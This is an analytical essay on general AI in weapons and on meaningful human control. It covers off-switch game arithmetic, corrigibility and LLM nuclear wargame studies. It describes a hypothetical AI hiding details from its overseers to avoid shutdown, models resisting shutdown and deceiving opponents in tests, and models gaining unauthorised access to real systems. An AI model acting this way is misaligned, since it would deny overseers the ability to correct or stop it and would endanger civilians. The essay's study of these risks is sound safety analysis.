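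*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the early use of military AI in American strikes in Somalia and found no evidence that it brought the promised reduction in civilian harm. Civilian harm rose after the AI was introduced, but this does not prove that AI caused the rise, since other features of the campaign may also have changed.

### Ship defences and better training

The best evidence against a pessimistic view comes from warships, which have carried defences with automatic modes for more than 40 years. Accidents have been rare. In 1991 an American frigate's Phalanx gun fired at a cloud of decoy metal strips and hit the battleship USS Missouri, injuring no one. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American plane that was towing a practice target, and both fliers survived. In December 2024 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook an American fighter for a missile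 and shot it down over the Red Sea, and both fliers ejected safely.

Automatic naval defences such as Aegis work in favourable conditions. A ship at sea has few civilians around it, and an object flying straight at it very fast is usually a weapon. A person also decides when the automatic mode is on. Ling's *Accountability in Data Centric Warfare* describes Aegis as a weapon that a person starts and that then targets by itself whatever meets a specific criterion. Nobody follows each shot, so the premise that operators cannot keep up is true of individual engagements. The good record comes from the narrow criterion and the decision to switch the system on.

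How a military trains its operators and what it expects of them also matter. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita compared the US Army's use of Patriot with the US Navy's use of Aegis, which does a similar job. The Army had taught its crews to rely on the automatic mode, while the Navy expected its officers to understand the system and adjust its settings to the situation. The Navy's approach gives people more to do than watch, but it did not prevent Aegis crews from shooting down Flight 655 and the jet in the Gettysburg incident.

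After the Vincennes disaster, the US Navy paid for years of research on how crews make decisions under stress. This research produced a display that showed the evidence for and against each possible identification of an aircraft. Jeffrey Morrison and colleagues tested it with eight experienced teams in simulated encounters in the 1990s. With the new display, the teams recognised critical contacts earlier, needed fewer messages to clarify the situation, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. The sample was small, and a simulator does not reproduce the fear of real combat. But the teams improved without the machines being slowed down, so engineers can reduce the time people need to understand a situation as well as give them more time.

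### From narrow systems to general AI

Much of this record concerns people, so it should also apply to officers supervising a general AI. They will be as prone to see what they expect as the crew of the Vincennes was, and no better suited than earlier operators were to watching a machine that is nearly always right. If the AI is more reliable than Patriot was, they will get even less practice at catching its mistakes.

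Evidence about the machines applies much less well to general AI. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that developers train modern AI rather than program it, and that nobody can reliably predict what it will do in conditions unlike its training. The group sees a great difference between air defence and the ground and urban operations in which armed forces now want to use such AI. Liu and Xu similarly distinguish automation, which follows fixed rules to a predictable outcome, from systems that derive their decisions from data, often in opaque ways.

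A good record proves little about new conditions. If a weapon fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 flawless engagements, one can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but only for engagements like those 300. The Phalanx gun's forty years of shooting at fast objects over open water provide almost no evidence about how often a general AI would misjudge a crowd in a city. Because the gun cannot mislead its operators, its record provides no evidence about how often a general AI would do so.

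General AI could also make supervision easier because, unlike any earlier weapon, it could answer an operator's questions about a target. The captain of the Vincennes could have asked it whether the aircraft was climbing and gotten a one-sentence answer. In the Minab case, an officer could have asked how old the file was and what the newest picture of the building showed.

People who supervised fast machines well usually had something to compare the machine with. Petrov could compare the satellites' alarm with the ground radars, which worked separately and had detected no missiles. If one general AI reads the radar data, summarises the intelligence, recommends the target and answers the officer's questions about it, all the evidence comes from the same source. An officer who doubts the recommendation then can't get an independent opinion by asking the AI to check it.

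## What control depends on when nobody can intervene

If nobody can follow a weapon's decisions as it makes them, its conduct depends on the limits people set beforehand and on what the AI tends to do within those limits. The goal premise is that without supervision, control depends on the AI's goals, and that nobody can yet verify them.

An AI's goals, in this sense, are the results its choices tend to bring about, including in situations its makers never considered. Engineers could read the goal of an early draughts program off its scoring rules, but they train a general AI on examples and feedback and then have to infer its goals from its behaviour. Wiener warned about machines with the wrong purpose, and researchers have since added that such a machine may also have reason to prevent people from correcting it.

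### Why many goals favour avoiding shutdown

Suppose a general AI directs drones that guard a bridge, and its only goal is to keep enemy vehicles from crossing. It estimates a 90% chance of success if it keeps running and a 40% chance if people shut it down and soldiers take over. Shutdown would cut its chance of success by more than half, so it has a reason to make shutdown less likely, even though nobody programmed it to protect itself. It could leave worrying details out of its reports, for instance. An AI with a different goal, such as delivering ammunition or mapping minefields, would have the same reason to avoid shutdown.

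The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described this pattern in 2008. He called self-preservation an instrumental goal, one that helps achieve many other goals. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a shorter version by Stuart Russell, one of its co-authors: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Some AI experts replied that a machine would resist shutdown only if somebody had programmed it to preserve itself. The bridge example shows why that is wrong in general, but it is right about many machines. A Phalanx gun can't work out that its operators might switch it off, because it has no model of them and cannot plan. Even a capable AI may have a goal that gives it little reason to resist, such as running a ship's interceptors for the next two minutes. For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that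 continued operation or extra resources could become useful to an AI, depending on its objective and constraints, but that not every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. Some general models have resisted shutdown or evaded monitoring in laboratory tests, so the worry is no longer purely theoretical.

### What corrigibility asks for

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues set out what a correctable AI would have to do. It would tolerate its makers' attempts to correct it or shut it down, or help them do so, and would not deceive or manipulate them. It would repair broken safety measures, such as a stop button, or at least tell somebody about them. It would also preserve people's ability to correct it when it changed its own program or built other systems.

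These are demanding requirements for the AI at the bridge. It would have to report that its link to headquarters was failing, even if the report led headquarters to shut it down. Any new software it wrote for the drones would also have to accept stop orders.

Soares and colleagues studied one way to achieve part of this, which is to adjust the AI's scoring so that it expects to do equally well whether or not people shut it down. The AI then has no reason to block the stop button, but also no reason to keep it working. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this method can at best make an AI indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off, which would be a serious fault in a missile defense system.

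In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied an AI that learns from experience while people keep interrupting it. They showed that some learning methods can still find the policy that would be best if nobody interfered, if the interruptions meet certain conditions. An AI trained this way would not learn to avoid the interruptions. But the result is about learning, and an armed force also needs to know what a trained AI will do when it can foresee a shutdown.

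### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a machine that tries to benefit a person but is unsure what the person wants, so the person's decision to stop it is useful information.

The off-switch game has two players, a machine and a person. The machine can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The person knows how much the action is worth to them, but the machine does not. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models this by having chance pick the value first and giving the machine only the probabilities.

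Suppose the action is a strike on a lorry. With probability 0.8 the lorry is a missile launcher and the strike is worth +10 to the commander. With probability 0.2 it is a milk lorry and the strike is worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. If the machine acts alone, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

If it defers to a person who always judges correctly, that person allows the strike on the launcher and stops the strike on the milk lorry:

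0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Deferring is worth 4 more than acting alone, so the machine has reason to keep its off switch working even without an order to do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person judges correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

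Now suppose that the person has no time to look at the picture and approves at random, half the time. Approval then says nothing about the lorry, so deferring is worth half of what acting alone is worth:

0.5 × 4 = 2

This is less than 4, so the machine does better by bypassing the person. Its goal and its uncertainty about the lorry are the same as before, and the only difference is that the person now has too little time to judge.

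### How much time the person needs

Most reviewers fall somewhere between these extremes. Let *q* be the chance that the person judges correctly, whichever kind of lorry it is. The person then allows a good strike with probability *q* and a bad one with probability 1 − *q*, so deferring is worth

0.8 × 10 × *q* − 0.2 × 20 × (1 − *q*) = 12*q* − 4

This exceeds 4 only if *q* is more than two thirds. A reviewer who is right 60% of the time does better than chance, but not well enough to give the machine a reason to wait for them.

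Suppose a reviewer starts out guessing and improves with time according to *q* = 1 − 0.5e<sup>−*t*/10</sup>, where *t* is the number of seconds available. The curve is invented, but its shape is reasonable because the first few seconds of looking at a picture usually help the most.

| Seconds per decision | Chance of judging correctly | Value of deferring | Value of acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
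| 0.6 | 53% | 2.3 | 4 |
| 4 | 66% | just under 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 82% | 5.8 | 4 |
| 30 | 98% | 7.7 | 4 |

The single reviewer of 200 drones had 0.6 seconds for each proposal, so their decisions would give the machine almost no useful information. If the same reviewer had 30 seconds per proposal, their decisions would be well worth waiting for.

Waiting can also cause a loss, because the launcher may fire or drive away in the meantime. If that loss is greater than 4, the machine does better by acting alone, even when the reviewer never makes a mistake. An armed force therefore can't always solve the problem by giving the reviewer more time, because the extra time improves the reviewer's judgement but may make the loss from waiting too large.

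If a reviewer approves everything, the worst form of automation bias, then deferring is worth exactly 4, the same as acting alone. Even the smallest loss from waiting then gives the machine a reason to act alone.

Ignoring a reviewer who guesses is right by the machine's own estimates, but those estimates may be wrong. Suppose that half the lorries are milk lorries. Acting alone is then worth −5, while a person who approves at random prevents half of the damage and reduces the loss to 2.5. The machine cannot detect this because it still estimates the share of milk lorries at one in five. People want an off switch partly to guard against such mistakes.

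### What the game assumes

The machine in the game is already trying to do what is best for the person. Under the goal premise, that is a large part of what nobody can verify. The AI at the bridge aims only to keep vehicles from crossing. It would learn nothing about how to do that from a person's decision to stop it, so it would have no reason to defer even to a perfect judge with unlimited time.

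The machine must also be unsure what its action is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a machine that is certain has reason to wait for a person's decision only if that person never makes a mistake. They give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool. An AI that overestimates its own judgement could come to treat an experienced officer the same way.

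Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that, beyond a certain point, making a machine more uncertain strengthens its reason to defer but makes it less useful, so designers can't simply maximize its uncertainty. The loss of usefulness grows faster when the machine has more actions to choose from. This is a problem for general AI, which armed forces value for its many options. A planner that can choose among thousands of ways to attack 200 targets would probably be harder to keep both deferential and useful than a gun that can only fire or hold its fire.

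Most of their analysis assumes that people occasionally choose wrongly when little is at stake and seldom when the stakes are high. Someone with half a second per decision will get important cases wrong about as often as trivial ones, so real reviewers under pressure may be closer to the coin-tosser in the example.

The game has a single decision, and the person's answer is the only new evidence the machine can get. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that this is a serious limitation. With other sources of information, a machine might disable its switch, find out more about the lorry by itself, and then decide. The model also includes only one person. In a military strike, the operator, the commander and the government may want different things.

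In the game, the machine can also bypass its switch freely, but engineers could change that. If it could not fire without a signal from the operator's console, its incentive to act without the operator would matter much less. The game is therefore best read as a warning against relying on an AI's willingness to wait for operators who have no time to think.

### What weapons add

Giving a general AI control of weapons removes steps at which people could have caught it. A general AI with dangerous goals that worked in an office would first need some means of doing serious harm. It might have to break into other computers, obtain money or deceive people into helping, and somebody could notice at each step. If it needed five such steps and people had a 30% chance of catching it at each one, it would get through undetected about 17% of the time. An AI that already directs a missile battery might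 need only one of the steps, and it would then get through 70% of the time. These numbers are made up to illustrate the effect.

Weapons are also designed to be hard to stop, because an enemy would use any off switch it could find. Engineers encrypt a drone's radio link, make it resist jamming, and have the drone verify that orders come from its own side. They also have to decide what the drone does when the link fails. If it stops whenever it loses contact, the enemy can stop it with a jammer, but if it carries on, it cannot receive its own commander's order to call off the attack.

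This also affects whether an AI has reason to obey a stop order. In the off-switch game, only the person can press the switch. In a war, the order might be a forgery. Suppose that a genuine order means the strike would hit the milk lorry, at −20, while an enemy forges orders only to save real launchers, which are worth +10. If the AI thinks the order is genuine with probability *r*, carrying on is worth

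10 × (1 − *r*) − 20 × *r* = 10 − 30*r*

So the AI should stop if *r* is above one third. Good encryption would put *r* near 1 for a genuine order, in which case hardening the weapon against the enemy also helps its owner. But if the commander has lost the usual equipment and calls on an open channel, the AI may have good reason to ignore a genuine order.

Training could make control harder. Developers may reward military drones for dodging, hiding from and misleading anyone who tries to bring them down, whereas developers of office software would treat self-preservation as a fault. For commanders to keep control, the AI would have to resist everyone except them, and tell them apart from everyone else during a battle.

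### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have studied how general models use armed force by having them play national leaders. One of the first such studies, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, simulated eight countries over two weeks, with one model acting for all eight. All five models tested tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, both now long out of date.

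*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and separately chose its actual one. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more severe one to represent accidents.

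At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. They also misled each other. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but at middle levels, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than its announcements.

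GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Payne scored escalation on a scale where 450 stands for tactical nuclear use and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's highest level was typically 175, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, its highest level was typically 900, and it won six out of eight games. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, but both times an accident in the simulation had pushed it there from a lower choice. Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once.

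These results don't show that the models would behave this way in a real crisis. Under the game's rules, the side that escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so a model trying to win had good reason to escalate. Payne also didn't test human players under the same rules. Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national security experts, in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and according to Payne, they found the models significantly more aggressive. Payne's study covered only 21 games, and newer models have since replaced all three that played.

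The effect of the deadlines is harder to explain away, because escalation gained territory in both kinds of game. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. Still, someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have judged it too cautious. This should worry armed forces, because it is easy to test an AI at leisure, but they would mostly use it under pressure.

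### How far developers can vouch for a model

AI companies try to find out whether their models are misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from what the developers intended. One of the most detailed attempts is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). It argues that the models it covers are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. The evidence comes from experience with earlier models, models that researchers deliberately trained in ways meant to go wrong, a review of the actual training, and direct tests of alignment. Anthropic also lists ways it could be mistaken, for example if its models recognise tests more often than it believes, or are misaligned only in circumstances that testers have not tried.

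Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the company's report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but required no redactions. METR questioned the company's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

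Anthropic's own case rests partly on the limits of what its models can do, starting with the claim that they are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". Giving a model missiles would remove some of that protection, though not all of it, because the model would not become a better planner or liar. But models are also becoming more capable. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found a low risk of catastrophe, this time from AI that speeds up AI research. It added that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

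The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

A clean test record is weak evidence that an AI is safe if a dangerous AI would recognise almost every test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI has dangerous goals, and that such an AI hides them when it recognises a test and visibly misbehaves when it doesn't. Suppose also that an AI with good goals passes every test. If the dangerous AI recognises nine tests in ten, it has almost no chance of passing a hundred in a row, so a clean record practically rules it out. If it recognises 999 in 1,000, it passes all hundred about 90% of the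 time, and a clean record lowers the chance that the AI is dangerous only from 10% to about 9%. Military exercises are probably easy to recognise, since they stay on a marked range and nobody gets hurt.

Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. It later searched about 481 million and found no other cases as serious.

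Even after the incidents, it was unclear what they showed about the models' goals. According to a list of criticisms discussed by Mowshowitz, Anthropic blamed the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals in a letter to Congress, and later backed away from that explanation. A model that mistakes a real system for a simulated one might do harm without having bad goals, but if it were running a weapon, that difference would hardly matter to the people it harmed.

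So the second half of the goal premise is currently correct. Developers' evidence about how their models tend to behave is good enough for many ordinary uses, but too weak to justify letting a model run weapons unsupervised.

### Would a dangerous AI need anyone to give it weapons?

Some people who are very worried about advanced AI see weapons as a distraction. They argue that keeping an AI out of missile batteries would make no difference if it were clever enough to defeat humanity, because it could take over existing weapons, get people to build new ones, or find a way to win without any.

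This is convincing for an AI that far surpasses people at everything. But intelligence is separate from access to the means of doing harm, and Sienicki and Sienicki list the two as distinct conditions for a catastrophe caused by an autonomous AI. A wide range of systems more capable than today's models, but unable to overcome every human defence, could do enormous damage with an army's weapons and much less without them. People will probably have systems in that range first. Keeping those systems away from weapons would also give people time to learn how to verify an AI's goals.

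The objection also assumes that takeover is the only outcome worth worrying about. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argued that cheap autonomous weapons could kill on a very large scale and make war between major powers more likely. He also thought that an international agreement on them would set a precedent for governing more powerful AI. None of these reasons depends on whether a superintelligent AI would need weapons, so critics can be right about superintelligence without answering him. They have a better case on priorities, because a campaign that gets AI out of drones but ignores what it does in data centres leaves the largest risk unaddressed.

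### Would a general AI understand its orders better?

The other objection is that general AI might be easier to control than the narrow software now used in weapons. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to spare soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and to call off attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians. An image classifier trained on pictures of tanks can't apply these rules. A general AI can read the rules of engagement, recognise a white flag on a vehicle it has never seen, and query an ambiguous order. If a commander said "stop those lorries", it would probably infer that blocking the road was enough.

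The talisman in Wiener's warning granted a wish in a way that anybody could see was not intended. A general AI would usually see that too, which is a good reply to this part of his warning. Armed forces that use narrow software instead will kill some people whom a general AI would have spared.

But a model that understands a rule may not follow it. When GPT-5.2 ordered nuclear strikes in Payne's simulation, it described them as "strictly limited to military targets" and said it was avoiding population centres. It evidently knew that attackers must spare civilians, but it still chose to use nuclear weapons on a large scale. Gemini explicitly threatened to attack population centres.

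Understanding its commander better can also weaken an AI's reason to accept correction. In the off-switch game, the machine defers because it is unsure what the person wants. An AI that had read all its commander's orders might be nearly certain, and would have little to gain from waiting for a tired officer to agree. That would do no great harm if the AI really did understand the commander, but if it only seemed to, its added confidence would make it harder to stop when it was wrong.

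An AI that knows the law well might also refuse an unlawful order to attack. This is compatible with corrigibility, though some officers would call it a loss of control, because corrigibility requires an AI to accept correction and shutdown but not to fire on every order. An armed force could therefore let an AI refuse to attack, provided that the AI always stopped when ordered.

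## Control exercised before the mission

*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) contrasts an expert archer who waits for a lull in the wind with a novice who shoots rashly. Neither can do anything once the arrow is in the air, but only the expert controls where it goes. A longer delay between the decision and its effect weakens control, because more can happen in between.

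In response to the argument about general AI, many defenders of autonomous weapons accept that people may be unable to supervise a weapon in real time. But they deny that its conduct then depends wholly on its goals, because people have already chosen where, when and with what it will fight. This answer is strong if those limits hold whatever the AI tries to do, but much weaker if they are only instructions the AI must interpret and obey.

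### From Article 36 to Horowitz and Scharre

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from campaigners who thought that setting limits beforehand was not enough. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence wrote that once a drone could search for a type of target and report back, it would be "only a small technical step" to let it fire by itself. Ministers were meanwhile promising that weapons would always be under human control. In *Killer Robots* (2013), the British campaign group Article 36 pressed the government to say what that promise meant.

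The group set three requirements for an attack. The people responsible for the attack must have enough information about the target area, the reason for choosing the target and the likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people responsible for the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

Article 36 pointed out that nobody expects to use a weapon without setting some parameters for its mission, so a rule that required only this would not exclude any weapon. It also tied control to individual attacks. One attack may hit several objects, but control stops being meaningful if a weapon makes several attacks that each require a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

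Two months later, a British minister told Parliament that a few defensive systems could run automatically but that a person always set the parameters, according to Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013). The group had rejected this kind of answer.

In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group made up largely of academics, called for commanders to have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, objected that soldiers have lacked full awareness of the target area since at least the catapult, and that even a thrown rock cannot be aborted. If most accepted weapons fail a definition of meaningful human control, that definition cannot identify what is new about autonomous weapons.

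Horowitz and Scharre proposed their own standard, which has three components. First, people must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they must know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that their actions are lawful. Third, engineers must have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed force must have trained its operators, so that people can control its use effectively. The standard does not require an abort button, but it excludes a person who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a bulb lights up, without knowing why.

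The two definitions differ most over what a person has to decide. Suppose the frigate captain lets an AI run the ship's interceptors for two minutes, and it fires forty times. For Horowitz and Scharre, one informed decision to switch the system on could cover all forty launches. Article 36 would ask whether any of the launches needed separate thought. Probably none would if the targets were missiles over open sea, but nearly all would if they were vehicles in a town.

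### "Control" and "judgment"

American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" rather than meaningful human control. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes the American delegation to the UN talks, which illustrated the difference with an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but approves its recommendations by reflex. That operator has plenty of control but exercises hardly any judgment. A commander who thinks carefully before switching on an automatic defence exercises judgment without directing any of the shots.

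The American phrase emphasises the quality of a person's decision, while the campaigners' phrase emphasises the person's control over what the weapon does. A commander could decide carefully and still send out a weapon that does something unexpected. The Pentagon's directive addresses this partly through testing, which Firlej and Taeihagh call control by design. It also requires a weapon that strays to break off or seek an operator's input, which they class as direct control. These two requirements bring the American standard closer to Horowitz and Scharre's than the dispute over wording suggests.

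Britain has since adopted a third phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement". In *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, UNA-UK welcomed the phrase for drawing a line but criticised its lack of detail.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define meaningful control in general, for cars as well as weapons. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an act if they decided on it in a way that is their own and that responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied this theory to people and machines working together, and arrived at two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

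The tracking condition requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a thermometer, whose mercury moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does. A weapon that tracks the right reasons would hold fire when a target surrenders, but not merely because the target had been repainted.

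The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a proper moral and technical understanding of what it can do and the possible effects of using it. That person can therefore answer for it. A commander who knows the law but not how the weapon recognises targets would not qualify.

Neither condition requires anyone to watch the weapon, so a well-understood automatic defence could meet both with no one at the console. Having an officer approve each target could still fail to meet either condition if the officer does not understand the recommendations.

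For a general AI, however, the tracking condition brings back the goal premise, because people would need to know a lot about the AI's goals to know that it would respond to the right reasons in an untested situation. Tracing is difficult too, since even a model's developers cannot reliably predict what it will do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain well what control before a mission would have to achieve, but people would still have to verify that the AI meets those conditions.

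### Four design properties and a ship's gun

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned the two conditions into four properties that engineers could aim for. Their own examples are a self-driving car and software that screens job applicants. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode is a harder case, because nobody can follow its individual shots.

First, the system should have an explicit domain of situations in which it can work and *ought* to work, and the machine should stay inside that domain. Engineers built part of this domain into the Phalanx gun, which fires only at fast objects coming towards the ship. The crew is mostly responsible for the moral part, because the gun cannot tell whether it ought to fire at a fast object. For example, one Phalanx shot down a target-towing plane, which it was able to hit but should not have.

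People and machines should also have compatible models of the situation and of each other's abilities. The crew's model of the gun can be accurate because the gun does so little. The gun has no model of the crew, and its model of a target is so crude that decoy strips can fool it.

The third property is that no one has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than they can use. This matters for fairness as well as safety. A sailor who has two seconds to stop a burst can't fairly be blamed for it. The captain should bear most of the responsibility, having had time to decide whether to switch on the automatic mode. The gun has this property if the navy assigns responsibility that way.

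Finally, the machine's actions should be explicitly traceable to the decisions of people who knew they were responsible. After a burst of fire, investigators should be able to find out who chose the settings and who switched the gun on, which a log can easily record.

The gun does fairly well without real-time supervision, largely because it is simple and its crew makes the moral judgements. A general AI might do better in some ways on the first two properties, since it could recognise a tow plane and take account of a tired crew. But the crew would understand the AI much less well than they understand the gun, and nobody could tell from a log of who switched it on why it chose a particular target. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that moral limits are the hardest to enforce and that their boundaries will stay unclear, partly because people disagree about them.

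### Limits and orders written in advance

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, proposed more concrete limits in May 2021. It called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict. It proposed restricting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, and to places without civilians. It also proposed limits on how long these weapons operate, over what area and at what scale, so that people could apply their judgment to a specific attack.

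*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) notes that, alongside these limits, the ICRC insisted on effective supervision and on people being able to intervene and switch the weapon off in time. An ICRC working paper (2019) had warned that having a person on the loop is "not a panacea", partly because of automation bias. Advance limits and supervision fail in different circumstances, which is a good reason to want both, but only the limits remain where a general AI is too fast to supervise.

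Devitt proposes what she calls an advance control directive, in which a commander would write binding instructions for a period when nobody can intervene. It is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves.

Most of the work would come before the commander signs the mission directive. The commander, lawyers, engineers and other experts would rehearse the mission in simulation, slowing down fast systems such as automatic cyber defences until people could examine each decision. They would speed up slow systems, such as underwater drones on long patrols, so that people did not lose interest. The directive would describe the weapon and the conditions in which it works. It would state which missions and settings the commander authorises, which laws apply, and what the commander wants and is willing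 to risk. It would also say who is responsible for what, set out safety procedures, explain how to recover damaged machines, and specify what records the weapon must keep for later review.

Devitt acknowledges that medicine also provides a warning. There is plenty of evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and patients can't foresee all the choices. War is no more predictable. She answers that engineers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that the machine "will not be capable of changing its mind about the agreement". That is reasonable for a torpedo, but for a general AI it assumes what is in dispute.

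### Ten minutes over four square kilometres

Suppose a commander sends out a drone that carries three small missiles and a general AI. The AI may attack mobile missile launchers inside a square two kilometres on each side, from 14:00 to 14:10. It cannot change the limits on the number of missiles, the area or the time, because the drone carries only three missiles and a separate device keeps them from exploding outside the square or after 14:10.

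| Limit | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | No strike after 14:10 | A strike at 14:08, although a ceasefire began at 14:06 |
| Four square kilometres | No strike outside the square | Who is inside the square at the time |
| Three missiles | At most three strikes | What the strikes set off, such as a fire at a fuel depot |
| One class of vehicle | Nothing for certain | Lorries that look like launchers, and decoys |

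The commander can use the three firm limits to work out a worst case. If each missile kills everyone within 20 metres, the three together cover about 3,800 square metres, less than a thousandth of the square. But an AI with bad goals, or a badly confused one, might hit the three most crowded spots, so the maximum number of direct deaths is the number of people there. If those spots are a clinic with 30 people and two farmhouses with six and five, the maximum is 41. If the commander moves the square to exclude the clinic, and the next most crowded spot is a field with two workers, the maximum drops to 13.

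The commander has reduced the worst harm the AI could do without knowing anything about its goals. This is the best answer to the goal premise, because the limit on harm would be the same whether the AI was faithful or treacherous.

The commander also has to count people who might arrive. In ten minutes, a bus carrying 40 passengers at 60 kilometres an hour could reach the square from ten kilometres away and raise the ceiling from 13 to 51. Somebody walking at five kilometres an hour could come from only about 800 metres away. If the mission lasted an hour, those distances would grow to 60 kilometres and five kilometres, and the commander's count would be of little use. Short missions are safer mainly because the commander's information has less time to go out of date.

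The limit to one class of vehicle is different because enforcing it requires recognising a launcher. A clock and a position sensor can't do that, and a second recognition program might make the same mistakes as the AI. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that is 95% confident it sees an enemy truck when the enemy has put out cardboard wheels to fool it. The figure describes how well the image fits the program's model, and the program has never seen the trick. Even if each strike really had a 95% chance of being correct, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong strike in three would be

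1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup> ≈ 14%

Decoys could make all three strikes wrong at once.

A limit on deaths doesn't limit the other consequences of a strike either. If the square lies near a border, one missile that kills a visiting foreign general could start a war. The limits also don't ensure that the mission succeeds. An AI that ignores three real launchers stays within every limit, but a commander who counted on it to destroy them might lose a city.

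### Giving the orders to a general AI

An AI can obey every word of a directive and still defeat its purpose. Suppose the commander chose the square because the enemy usually parks launchers in its fields, far from a village in one corner. Today the launchers are in a wood just outside the square. The AI flies its unarmed scout drones low over the wood until the frightened crews drive off along the only road, which runs through the village. It then destroys three launchers between the houses. It has kept to the directive's limits on time, area, number of missiles and class of vehicle. The commander could forbid this tactic in the next directive, but only after thinking of it or seeing it.

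The obvious remedy is to state the purpose as well as the rules, as officers do with human subordinates. Devitt argues that commanders need the freedom to adapt, and recalls that a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British at Goose Green in the Falklands War. But she expects orders for machines to be more detailed than orders for people. Detailed orders break down when something unexpected happens, but the looser an order is, the more it depends on the AI's goals to fill the gaps.

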